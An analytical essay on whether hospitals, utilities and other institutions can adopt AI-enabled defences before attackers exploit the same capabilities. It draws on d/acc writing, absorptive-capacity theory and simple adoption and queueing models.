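# Absorptive capacity and defensive acceleration: can institutions adopt AI defences in time?

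## What does defensive acceleration ask of defenders?

Defensive acceleration is the strategy of speeding up the development of technologies that protect people relative to those that harm them. Typical examples of protective technologies are vaccines, air filters, and software that finds security flaws so that the owner can fix them. The strategy was named in late 2023 and has two abbreviations, d/acc and def/acc, which refer to slightly different programmes. People who work on AI policy have since adopted it because they worry that AI models able to help with hacking or biological weapons will eventually reach people who want that help. For them, it increasingly means giving advanced AI to defenders, preferably before attackers have it.

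Supporters of defensive acceleration have written a great deal about which tools to build, but much less about the hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers who would have to use them.

### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of international relations have debated since the 1970s when attacking is easier than defending, and how this affects war and peace. Their central concept is the offence-defence balance, which compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing it. An essay on the blog The Course Correct explains it with invented countries. If an invader must spend three times as much to seize half of a mountainous neighbour as the neighbour spends to stop it, the balance is 3:1 and favours defence. If the invader wants the whole territory, the neighbour has to spread a small population thin, and the ratio may fall to 1:1. For a more exposed country facing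 the same invader, the ratio might be 1:2, which favours offence.

Each combination of attacker, target and aim therefore has its own balance, and no single figure describes a technology or the world. The essay uses this point to criticise "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that inventing defensive tools is most of what safety requires. Walls against one rival can even make a country a more tempting target for another rival's biological weapons, because the walls also stop the disease from spreading back. The essay still supports some defensive acceleration, provided people attend to execution, scale and the institutions involved.

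The defender's side of the ratio should be the cost of a defence that works, and the price of the tool may be a small part of that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker must spend 100 to break into a hospital, and that the hospital must spend 20 on finding flaws and 80 on fixing them to keep the attacker out. The ratio is 1:1. An AI tool that makes finding flaws free cuts the hospital's cost to 80 and moves the ratio to 1.25:1, a modest gain even though the tool did its job perfectly. If the same tool also halves the attacker's cost, because attackers look for flaws too, the ratio becomes 50:80 and the hospital is worse off than before.

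### What Buterin and Clifford want to speed up

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc in an essay of November 2023. At the time, "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, wanted technology in general to advance faster, while others feared that advanced AI could end in catastrophe and wanted to slow it down. Buterin agreed with the accelerationists about the benefits of technology and with those worried about AI, and argued that people should choose which technologies to push. The "d" stands variously for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he gave the examples of homes with their own solar power, satellite internet that survives damage on the ground, early detection of epidemics, and clean indoor air. His list also includes computer security and tools for sorting truth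 from falsehood online.

Buterin's reasons are as much political as practical. He thinks free government does best where attack is hard, as in Switzerland behind its mountains, and worst in places like the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. When attack is easy, somebody will offer protection and may then stay in charge for good, so he insists on decentralisation. In *d/acc* (2025), a review of the idea one year on, he asks for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in power. He rejects a general slowdown because delay does harm and because whoever cheats on it gets ahead.

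Buterin says less about who will adopt these defences. In his 2025 essay, he imagines a new virus in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. Pocket air testers get a software update within a day or so, and vaccine instructions should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing at first because they rely on the air filters and ventilation around them. The outbreak ends within two months because the filters had already cut transmission so far that it was enough for 60% of people to follow a simple protocol on masks and staying home. This outcome depends heavily on equipment that somebody bought, fitted and maintained in a vast number of buildings years earlier, but the story starts after they had done it. Buterin recognises this gap. Everyone agrees in theory that indoor air filtering is important, he told 80,000 Hours, "But where's the actual effort to make that happen everywhere?"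 He guessed that measures of this kind would take at most about $5 billion of government money and no coercion. If he is even roughly right, neither a lack of technology nor its price explains why so few rooms have a filter.

*d/acc* offers two remedies that bear on adoption. Buterin would consider legal liability for the owners or operators of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do catastrophic harm, which would give everyone with a server or a laboratory a reason to secure it. He also suggests starting with cryptocurrency communities, which like trying new things and could serve as a testbed. Liability would give a water company a motive to protect its pumps, but the company would still have to find an engineer who knows how. Cryptocurrency communities are also very different from organisations such as county hospitals, so what works in the testbed may not work there.

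Funding defence is also difficult. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to the first essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen objected that d/acc leaves open how to make safety and security more profitable. Both are partly public goods, meaning that people who do not pay for them benefit anyway, so markets supply too little of them. Nielsen gives the example of Covid vaccine makers, who captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin's 2025 essay responds in part with new schemes for funding public goods, but these mostly pay the people who make the tools.

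Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First and advised the British government on its AI Safety Institute, uses the other abbreviation, def/acc. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) defines it as building technology to protect people from the biggest threats they face, from pandemics and cybercrime to powerful AI and nuclear war. He writes that society can "blunt the spear", by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or "strengthen the shield", and he recommends the second. He largely leaves out Buterin's suspicion of central authority. Missile defence is one of his examples, and he asks what tools governments will need against terrorists with better hacking abilities. On his website he has since described def/acc even more loosely, as companies "that make a future with powerful AI go well".

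Clifford calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch". That is understandable from his position, since he was announcing a programme that paid founders a stipend for twelve weeks and could then invest in their companies. A founder's job is to build the technology, while the customer bears the cost of adopting it.

### Why the time is limited

Defenders have limited time to do this, and Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) gives the clearest account of why. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing models and building safeguards into them.

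She begins with two opposing trends. Each year, training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, costs more, while reaching any fixed level of ability costs less because chips and training methods improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

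A government that only wants to monitor the most advanced AI models can concentrate on a few enormous data centres. But the level of ability needed to help a novice hack a power grid is fixed, and each year more people can afford a model that reaches it. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, and would still miss some. She writes that an AI task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Buterin's rule of thumb is five years from supercomputer to laptop. On either estimate, restricting access delays the spread of a capability but cannot prevent it for ever.

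Toner concludes from this that society should use the delay to strengthen its defences. Many advocates of open AI models conclude only that restriction is pointless, which she thinks leaves the original danger unchanged. She calls the delay an adaptation buffer, meaning the period between foreseeing a dangerous AI capability and its becoming widely available. The buffer differs a little from a head start, which is the time between defenders' access to a capability and attackers' access to it, because the buffer can begin with a forecast, before anyone has the capability. Better forecasting or holding back wide release for a while can lengthen it. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

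She suggests mostly large public projects for using the buffer, and offers them as a non-specialist's sketch. Governments could teach the operators of critical infrastructure what is coming and help them rework their security. Software companies could build the newest AI abilities into defensive products that customers already have. For biology, she mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, neither of which needs advanced AI. She also considers the argument that defenders will always have the stronger model and can use it to beat attackers with the weaker one. She grants that this may work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of the effort.

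Toner herself worries that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or that it might prove "extremely difficult to overhaul the cybersecurity practices of critical infrastructure providers". She gives the second worry only one sentence, but it matters a lot because helping those providers is the first item on her list for cybersecurity. If they cannot change in time, much of the buffer is wasted, however long it is. She still prefers making the most of buffers to restricting access. But she says she does not much like humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

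Bernardi and colleagues had made a similar but more general argument a year earlier. They distinguish adaptation from measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who gets them. Adaptation reduces the harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent, and it can work at three points. If a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can avoid the attack by making staff names and addresses hard to find, defend against it with training and warning tools, or remedy the damage afterwards, for instance by having planted false documents among the real ones. Society has to keep spotting risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and measuring the results, and Bernardi and colleagues call its capacity to do this resilience.

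They expect responses to be hard to put into practice. People may not share an understanding of what to do, countries may fail to coordinate, and organisations may lack the technical skill, money or institutional capacity. Their precedent is smoking, where decades passed between wide understanding of the harm and effective measures against it. They warn that AI may raise problems faster than society can implement solutions. Their recommendations still include releasing frontier models in stages and using defensive AI, for which they cite Buterin.

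### From a working tool to a protected person

The most pointed complaint from inside the movement is *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, by Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity. He breaks the strategy into three steps. The first is to choose a domain that matters and find the technologies in it that probably favour defence. The second is to develop those sooner, faster or further than the ones that favour attackers or help both sides equally. The third is to "execute for uplift", by which he means planning in advance how to speed up the defenders and carrying out the plan once the technology exists. In biosecurity, he would back methods for tracing an engineered germ to the laboratory that made it over AI protein design, which can improve a vaccine or a pathogen about equally well.

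He thinks execution is the step people miss most, because "the tool isn't the defence." He describes a familiar sort of research paper, whose summary promises that a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development. Too often, he says, no one has checked that vaccine developers need the tool, or told them it exists. It may be no better than what they use now, or they may be unable to fit it into their work quickly, for example because bad documentation delays them by a month.

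Moulange expects businesses to do better here because customers start paying only when a product is useful to them, which is a fair point in favour of Clifford's start-ups. But much defensive work has no paying customer. For that work, he wants developers to confirm that users want the tool, give them early prototypes and measure how much it helps. Researchers already run randomised trials of how much AI helps undergraduates with laboratory biology, and he would like the same trials run with expert defenders. He also reports that many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had yet to benefit from any special access scheme at a major AI company.

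His questions point to a series of steps that must all be completed before anyone is safer. A regional hospital that wants to use an AI tool to find vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could use, first needs access to the tool, and the developer may not have thought of hospitals. Someone on the staff has to test it on the hospital's own systems and compare it with what they already have. Buying it involves a budget cycle, a contract and probably a lawyer who asks what patient data the supplier will see. The hospital then has to connect the tool to a network that includes scanners and pumps of very different ages, some of which staff are afraid to switch off. Staff need training to tell a serious finding from a false alarm, and they have to keep acting on the findings every week, even after the enthusiast who brought the tool in has left. Patients are no safer until someone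 installs the patch, the change to the software that removes the flaw.

The links do not always come in this order, and some defenders can skip a few. The maintainer of an open-source project, often an unpaid volunteer, may get a tool free and need no approval from a purchasing department. The owner of a phone that updates automatically doesn't have to do anything, because the manufacturer has done the work once for every customer. Toner's idea of building new AI abilities into software that people already run would have much the same effect. For everyone else the delays add up, and a tool that gets stuck at any link before routine use provides no protection.

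### The hidden premise

Attackers have a chain too. They have to get hold of the capability, learn to use it, pick a victim and carry out the attack. The premise on which defensive acceleration rests is therefore a comparison between two chains: *enough defenders must get from first access to working protection before attackers get from first access to a successful attack, counting whatever head start the defenders have.*

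For a single defender, this condition is D < H + A, where D is the time the defender needs to complete the chain, H is the head start, and A is the time attackers need once they have the capability. Suppose defenders get a model nine months early and attackers then need three months to turn it into a working attack. A hospital that takes ten months to put its defence into use is in time, and one that takes eighteen is six months late. Differential access, the practice of giving vetted defenders a capability earlier or more fully than everyone else, raises H but does not reduce D unless the developer also helps with the later links in the chain.

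The share of defenders needed depends on the threat. In Buterin's imagined pandemic, 60% is enough, because everyone who avoids infection also protects the people they would have infected. Computer security offers less of this shared protection. A hospital that installs a patch does little to protect an unpatched hospital across town, and an attacker can look for the unpatched one. Where a single failure could black out a region, even a small share of late defenders may be too many.

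Whether the premise holds depends on how quickly defenders move relative to attackers, not on their speed alone. D also varies widely between organisations that receive the same tool on the same day. Much of this variation comes from what management researchers call absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge or tools, take them in and use them.

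## What lets an organisation absorb a new tool?

Cohen and Levinthal's *Innovation and Learning* (1989) argues that a firm has to work to use other people's discoveries, and that firms do research partly to become good at this. Economists had traditionally treated research that leaks out of a laboratory as free to anyone who wants it. Cohen and Levinthal's better-known paper, *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), argues that a firm's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to use outside discoveries, depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects.

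### Why new knowledge needs old knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal begin with individual memory. People remember a new idea by linking it to ideas they already have, so the more they know about a subject, the faster they learn more of it. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who were new to programming languages. Similarly, personal computers at first spread faster among people and firms that had already used larger machines.

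An organisation also has to get knowledge from the person who finds it to the people who need it. Many firms rely on a "gatekeeper", an employee who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. Those colleagues must know enough to understand the explanation, so one expert cannot supply a whole organisation's absorptive capacity. A hospital's security engineer may understand a new tool's findings but be unable to get the department that owns the vulnerable scanner to act on them.

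Hiring consultants helps less than one might expect, because some of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm. Newcomers learn its routines, its unusual requirements and who can help with what only by working there. For example, a contractor who has fixed the same flaw at fifty water companies still has to find out which pumps the next company can safely stop.

### Lockout

What a firm learns makes later learning easier, so absorptive capacity builds up over time. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. This is partly because a firm without expertise can't tell which developments matter, so it keeps its old opinion of the field and sees no reason to invest in absorptive capacity. A firm, they write, "needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately". If the firm does notice an opportunity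 later, it has to spend more to exploit it than a firm that kept up, because it must also learn what it missed. Staying out can therefore be rational, even after major advances.

They present lockout as an extreme case, and being behind also has an advantage. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, apply the idea of absorptive capacity to whole economies and point out that a country far behind has more to copy, so each successful imitation moves it further forward. It catches up only if this advantage outweighs its shortage of people able to do the copying.

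Competition also matters. According to Cohen and Levinthal, only firms that pursue new technology aggressively seem to survive in some industries, such as semiconductors. Where competition is weaker, firms that ignore new technology can last for a long time. A municipal water supplier is unlikely to go out of business, so it could remain unable to absorb new technology for decades.

### What free knowledge is worth

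The 1989 paper expresses the theory as an equation for a firm's technical knowledge:

z = M + g × (θ × ΣMⱼ + T)

- z is the firm's stock of technical knowledge.
- M is the knowledge it gets from its own research.
- ΣMⱼ is the knowledge that all its competitors get from theirs.
- θ is the share of the competitors' knowledge that leaks out, from 0 (perfect secrecy) to 1 (none).
- T is relevant knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from universities and government laboratories.
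- g is absorptive capacity, the share of all this outside knowledge that the firm can use, also from 0 to 1.

A firm can absorb more outside knowledge when it does more research of its own, and less when that knowledge is harder to learn. Its own research therefore both produces new knowledge and helps it use other people's research.

In this invented example, two firms operate in separate markets. Each firm's competitors do 120 units of research, half of which leaks out, and universities offer another 40 units. The outside knowledge available to each firm is 0.5 × 120 + 40 = 100. The first firm does 20 units of research and can use 60% of what is available, so its total is 20 + 60 = 80. The second does 2 units and can use only 5%, so its total is 2 + 5 = 7. If a university then publishes another 100 units free of charge, the first firm gains 60 and the second gains 5, and the gap between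 their totals grows from 73 to 128.

Like the university, a developer that gives every hospital a free AI tool for finding flaws raises T, and most of the benefit goes to the hospitals that were already good at security.

The same equation also suggests how a firm with little expertise could benefit from a new tool. Cohen and Levinthal note that if a firm can use outside knowledge without any special expertise, its own research makes no difference to its absorptive capacity. They expect innovations built fully into equipment, such as "user friendly" computers, to spread faster than those that require skilled users. If a supplier made the tool so simple that both firms could use 90% of the original 100 units, the second firm would gain 90 instead of 5. Without that simplification, it would need 1,800 units of free knowledge to gain the same 90. This is the best theoretical case for AI that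 does the whole job, including the repair, over AI that gives somebody else a longer list of problems to solve.

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorptive capacity directly, so they tested the theory by looking for its effect on research budgets. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is hard to use. Basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science because nobody has tailored it to the firm's needs. The data covered 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms in the mid-1970s, and research managers had rated how relevant eleven fields of science were to their industries on a seven-point scale. In one estimate, an extra point of relevance went with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales for a basic field and lower by 0.08% of sales for an applied one.

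Computer science was an exception. Although it is an applied field, its effect was like that of some basic ones. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that this was because firms need more staff to keep up with a field that produces knowledge so quickly. If so, an organisation that could barely keep up with computer security in 2020 may need a larger team to do so now, unless AI does some of the work.

Their statistics fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. Later studies often find that firms which do more research also profit more from their rivals' research. *R&D/Returns Causality* calls this a puzzle, because a firm that does half of an industry's research can't have much to learn from rivals that do 5% each. It suggests that some firms may be more able, and that this ability explains both their research spending and their returns. In that case, paying a weak organisation to do more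 research or training would help it less than the equation implies.

### Buying a tool and using it

An organisation can understand a tool and still not change what it does. *Absorptive capacity* (Zahra and George, 2002) therefore separates potential from realised capacity. Potential capacity consists of acquisition (finding and obtaining outside knowledge) and assimilation (making sense of it). Realised capacity consists of transformation (changing routines so that old and new knowledge work together) and exploitation (getting results from the change).

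A hospital that subscribes to an AI scanner and understands its reports has potential capacity. It has realised capacity once a serious finding reliably leads to a work order, an agreed time for switching the machine off, and a patch. Zahra and George think a trigger such as a crisis often starts the process, and that contact between departments helps turn potential capacity into realised capacity. Most of the help AI developers can easily give, such as early access, briefings and documentation, adds to potential capacity.

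The same distinction affects how people count adopters. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, studied technologies that many firms buy but few use. They plotted the cumulative number of firms that had acquired a technology and the number that had deployed it, and called the distance between the two curves the assimilation gap. If 70 out of 100 power companies have bought a tool but only 20 run it, someone who counts sales will conclude that most of the industry has adopted it, even though 80 companies get no protection from it.

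Fichman and Kemerer measured the gap for three kinds of software technology. They found moderate but significant gaps for relational databases and for "fourth-generation" programming languages, which were designed to speed up programming. The gap was very pronounced for computer-aided software engineering tools, which automate parts of software design. They expect large gaps where a technology is hard to learn, and where it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. A firm may buy such a technology because it expects everyone else to adopt it, then find that it cannot use the technology or that the others did not adopt it.

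A gap between buying a tool and deploying it is not always a failure, since some buyers may deploy it eventually, and waiting can even be sensible. *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, discusses the suggestion that many organisations put off adopting a complex technology until it is easier to learn. The delay does them little harm with ordinary business software, but it uses up the head start when a defence has to be working before attackers arrive.

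### What armed forces need besides money

The political scientist Michael Horowitz reached a similar view from military history. He set out his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly summarises. He argues that two requirements largely govern how a military innovation spreads once others know about it. The first is financial intensity, the money needed to adopt the innovation, which depends on the cost of the hardware and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The second is organisational capital, the capacity for internal change that adoption requires. An innovation requires a lot of organisational capital when it disrupts what the organisation regards as its main task or threatens the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots.

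Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both. As Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the Royal Navy, which was the best in the world at using battleships, invented the carrier in 1918 but thought of it mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and worked out that a carrier could be a floating airfield that attacks on its own. Even after everyone knew this, the Soviet Union tried for decades to copy it and failed, because launching and recovering planes while coordinating with the rest of a fleet is very difficult. Most countries turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles instead.

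Horowitz classes nuclear weapons as enormously expensive but fairly easy to fit into an existing organisation, so money was the main barrier and they favoured the great powers. Many AI defences, by contrast, are probably cheap but require a lot of reorganisation, so subsidies and free access lower only the smaller barrier. On his theory, the slowest adopters of such tools may include large, old and successful institutions that could easily afford them.

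How much an organisation must reorganise to use a tool depends on the tool's design. Horowitz contrasts Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone video, with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously. Maven was easier to adopt because it threatened nobody's status, while bureaucratic resistance helped keep the X-47B out of production. By analogy, software that helps a hospital's technicians with repairs they already make should spread faster than a system that lets the security team overrule doctors about when to take a machine offline.

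### Public bodies

Both theories are about organisations with rivals. A firm that neglects new technology loses customers, and a navy that neglects it may lose a war. A public hospital or water authority usually has no competitor, and the attackers it worries about may not appear for years. Its procurement rules can take much of the choice away from the people who will use the tool. It also works to an annual budget, which makes absorptive capacity hard to fund because the benefits are intangible and come later. A training post is easy to cut in a bad year, and if Cohen and Levinthal are right, the cut makes learning more expensive in every year that follows.

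One advantage of having no competitors is that police forces and public hospitals have little commercial reason to hide a good defence from one another, so θ can be close to 1. But few of them do research in computer security, so M is close to zero and their absorptive capacity has to come from elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal say that firms also gain it from running their own production and from sending staff on advanced courses. It comes as a by-product of daily work only when the new knowledge is close to that work, and running a reservoir, for example, teaches people very little about software flaws. An organisation in that position has to build the capacity deliberately, and it may never occur to anyone to do so.

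Harvey, Skelcher and colleagues (2010), in *Absorptive Capacity in a Non-Market Environment*, nevertheless thought the concept worth applying to public bodies, and offered propositions for others to test. Butler and Ferlie (2019), in *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations*, explain the reasoning behind this line of work, which is that British governments have put public agencies under market-like pressure by setting performance targets and punishing failure severely. The same researchers observed that agencies often respond badly to published information about their own poor performance. This suggests that a list of vulnerabilities may not prompt them to act.

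### Can anyone measure it?

There are few studies of absorptive capacity in public bodies, and none of those below concerns a security tool. Hodgkinson, Hughes and Hughes (2012), in *Absorptive capacity and market orientation in public service provision*, sent a national questionnaire to 1,060 providers of public leisure services, both in-house and external, to find out how an organisation's ability to learn affects the link between paying attention to the market and performing well. According to Butler and Ferlie's summary, absorptive capacity mattered for the in-house public providers but not for the external private ones. This mildly supports using the concept outside the market, though a leisure centre learning from its customers has an easier task than a power company rebuilding its security.

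Between 2009 and 2012, academics and project managers developed a method for mapping who was helping a project and who was blocking it. Butler and Ferlie's study used 41 interviews to trace what happened next. Of the seven organisations that took part, only an English police force and a local education partnership adopted the method. A police manager used it to win over colleagues who were holding back money for two number-plate recognition systems, which later flagged more than a million vehicles of interest. Two other police departments then took up the method. The partnership's progress is harder to judge because the government closed the school-building scheme that funded its project. Butler and Ferlie give much of the credit to middle managers, who had enough freedom to change routines and were less exposed to high-level politics.

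That is useful advice about whom to help, but the paper cannot establish it because it analyses only the two adopters. The five organisations that did not adopt may have had equally capable managers. Butler and Ferlie also treat better performance as the sign of absorptive capacity. If an agency is judged to have the capacity by whether its project succeeds, the concept cannot explain why the project succeeded or failed.

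Horowitz sees the same problem in arguments about an organisation's culture, which he says carry a "risk of tautology" because it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried. His own theory partly avoids this by using signs that anyone can check beforehand, such as an organisation's age, its research spending and how broadly it defines its task. However, in an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange about his work on terrorist groups, critics disputed the choice of signs, arguing that a group's size is a better guide to its flexibility than its age.

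The wider literature also uses the concept loosely. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counts more than 10,000 publications that cite it in its first twenty years. Butler and Ferlie quote reviewers who find the concept's basis still unclear, or who complain that researchers treat it as a concrete thing and adapt it to whatever they are studying. Studies of firms commonly measure it by research spending and patents, which a county hospital may not have.

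A more promising approach is to measure the ingredients of absorptive capacity before the tool arrives. *Operationalizing the Competency Assessment of Organizational Absorptive Capacity* (2025) does this for a Thai government agency by comparing the skills of staff at each level with the skills their jobs require. Testing the theory would mean scoring many agencies this way, giving them all the same tool and seeing whether the high scorers put it to use sooner. For security, a good measure would be how long each organisation took to install its last few urgent patches.

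Defensive acceleration can be tested without settling what absorptive capacity is, because anyone with the right two dates can measure a defender's delay directly.

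## How slow can defenders be before a head start is wasted?

Suppose every hospital in a country gets access to a new defence on the same day, and that in each successive period of fixed length, half of the hospitals still without it put it into use. Physicists describe radioactive decay in the same way and call the period a half-life. If h is the half-life of adoption and H is the head start, the share of hospitals still exposed when attackers get the capability is:

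exposed share = 2^(−H/h)

With a hypothetical head start of six months, a half-life of one month leaves about 2% of hospitals exposed, and a half-life of 12 months leaves 71%. A government could reduce the 71% by persuading AI developers to lengthen the head start or by helping hospitals adopt faster. Lengthening the head start to nine months leaves 59% exposed, while halving the half-life to six months leaves 50%. Only the ratio of head start to half-life matters, so halving the half-life has the same effect as doubling the head start. Reducing exposure to 10% takes about 3.3 half-lives. For the slow hospitals that is 40 months, longer than the couple of years that Toner gives for an AI task to become possible on a laptop.

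*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses the same curve to model how quickly patches are installed, with a half-life of about 100 days based on data from Nappa and colleagues (2015). At that rate, 29% of machines would still lack a patch after 180 days. Adopting an AI security tool involves much more than installing a patch, so adoption probably has a longer half-life.

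### Where the formula misleads

On the exponential curve, adoption is fastest on the first day, which is rarely true of a new tool. Adoption often follows an S-curve instead, in which a few organisations adopt early, most follow later, and stragglers come last. If 2% of hospitals adopt at once and half have adopted after 12 months, an S-curve leaves 88% still exposed after six months, compared with 71% on the exponential curve. After two years it leaves only 2% exposed, compared with 25%. If adoption looks like this, short head starts are worth less than the formula implies and long ones are worth more.

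Some organisations may never adopt. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that some systems can never be patched, although their curve eventually reaches everyone. If 20% of hospitals can never patch, the one-month half-life leaves 21% exposed after six months instead of 2%, and no head start is long enough to bring the figure below 20%.

Early results can also be misleading when fast and slow organisations are mixed together. Suppose adoption has a half-life of one month in half of the hospitals and two years in the rest. About 26% of all hospitals adopt in the first month. An official who fitted a single exponential curve to that figure would expect 2.5% to still be exposed after a year, but the true share would be 35%, nearly all of them slow hospitals.

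### Speeding up one step

A defender's delay is the sum of several steps, so the benefit of speeding up one of them depends on how long the others take. Suppose finding a flaw takes 60 days, writing the fix 14, releasing it 30 and installing it 180, for a total of 284 days. An AI tool that finds the flaw in one day cuts the total to 225 days, a reduction of only about a fifth. Halving the installation time would save 90 days, which is more than the whole search takes.

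Once a supplier releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to locate the flaw, as Lohn and Jackson's policy brief of the same title (2022) points out. The 180 days of installation that follow are therefore especially dangerous. Faster searching doesn't shorten them, but it does help against attackers who would have found the flaw themselves during the first 104 days.

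In the records the brief draws on, about 80% of vulnerabilities already had a patch on the day they became public, so writing patches faster achieves little. Lohn and Jackson estimate that eliminating the delay in writing patches would lower the peak of exposure by about 13%, while installing patches five times faster would lower it by about 25%. The difference grows with time. The brief says that faster installation would decrease the number of exposed computers on day 100 by "400 percent". A decrease of more than 100% is impossible, but their installation curve supports the general point. If the number of unpatched machines halved every 20 days instead of every 100, only 3% of machines would still lack an available patch on day 100, rather than 50%.

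### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

These sums assume that each flaw gets the staff's attention as soon as it arrives. In practice flaws queue. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes the queue with a simple equation:

change in backlog = a − r

Here a is the number of flaws needing action that arrive in a period, and r is the number the staff fix, which cannot exceed their capacity. Suppose a team can fix 40 flaws a month and normally receives 30. If an AI tool raises that to 100, the backlog grows by 60 a month and reaches 720 after a year. If arrivals then return to 30, the team can fix only ten old flaws a month, so clearing the backlog takes another six years.

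Delays lengthen well before the team reaches its capacity. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result for queues in which flaws arrive at random and staff fix them one at a time. The average time from a flaw's arrival to its fix is 1/(capacity − arrivals). If 30 flaws arrive each month and staff can fix 40, the average is a tenth of a month, or about three days. If 39 arrive, it is a whole month. An organisation that normally installs patches quickly may therefore become slow just when AI is finding the most flaws.

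Overload can also make staff worse at choosing what to fix first. In Faghani's model, once flaws arrive faster than staff can assess them, staff start to fix trivial ones before dangerous ones, so each month of delay does more harm. The size of this effect is an assumption, but the mechanism is plausible for a hospital with one security engineer.

How long the surge lasts depends on where the flaws come from. Old software contains a stock of undiscovered flaws, and programmers keep adding new ones. AI can exhaust that stock, after which flaws will be found at roughly the rate programmers introduce them. Faghani's condition for a stable queue is that average arrivals stay below average capacity over the long run. A team can meet this condition and still spend years recovering from the initial surge.

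Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (*Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, 2026) tested a more elaborate queueing model on bug reports from open-source software and security tickets from a global logistics company. Using only the times when problems entered and left the queue, they estimated the number of staff at work and their output with 91–96% accuracy. This is good evidence that limited staff time shapes real backlogs. They also found that flaws arrive in bursts, so a team with enough capacity for an average month can still fall far behind in a bad one.

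### How the damage adds up

How bad 25% exposure is depends on how one organisation's failure affects the rest. In the simplest case, each hospital bears its own loss, and total damage is proportional to the share exposed. But reducing exposure can help less than this implies. If criminals have the staff to attack only 50 hospitals a year and can tell which ones are exposed, cutting the number of exposed hospitals from 700 to 350 prevents no attacks. The number of victims starts to fall only when fewer than 50 exposed hospitals remain.

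Other cases depend on the least protected member of a group. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses a city wall to explain three cases, building on distinctions Jack Hirshleifer analysed in 1983. In the total effort case, the wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work. In the weakest link case, attackers can climb over at the lowest point, so only the height there matters. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so one excellent builder is enough. A phone maker that updates every handset automatically comes close to the best shot case.

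A power grid is closer to the weakest-link case, as is a hospital network in which staff at any site can log in to shared records. No member gains from being better protected than the worst-protected one, so in Varian's model the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of effort for all. Adding members makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one for whom protection is very expensive.

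Buterin suggests making the owners of hacked equipment legally liable, but Varian finds that in weakest-link cases it is not generally enough to make a party pay for damage regardless of how careful it was. A court has to set a standard of care and make those who fall short of it pay.

Outbreaks of a contagious threat shrink once protection passes a threshold. If each person with a disease would infect 2.5 others in an unprotected population, fully protecting 60% of people at random cuts that number to one. Each case leads to about 1.1 more at 55% protection and 0.9 at 65%, so a small difference in adoption can decide whether an epidemic grows.

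The table applies these rules to the same invented head start of six months. The third column assumes that attackers can enter a network of 20 hospitals through any exposed one, and that each hospital's exposure is independent of the others'.

| Half-life of adoption | Share exposed | Chance that a network of 20 has a way in | Is a 60% threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 27% | Yes |
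| 3 months | 25% | More than 99% | Yes |
| 6 months | 50% | More than 99% | No |
| 12 months | 71% | More than 99% | No |

A three-month half-life would be fast enough to stop the epidemic but would do almost nothing to protect the network. Even with the one-month half-life, a network of 200 hospitals would have a 96% chance of containing at least one exposed member.

Computer attacks can have thresholds as well, when an intruder moves from one machine to the next. In Faghani's model an intrusion dies out if:

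κ × ρ(M) < δ

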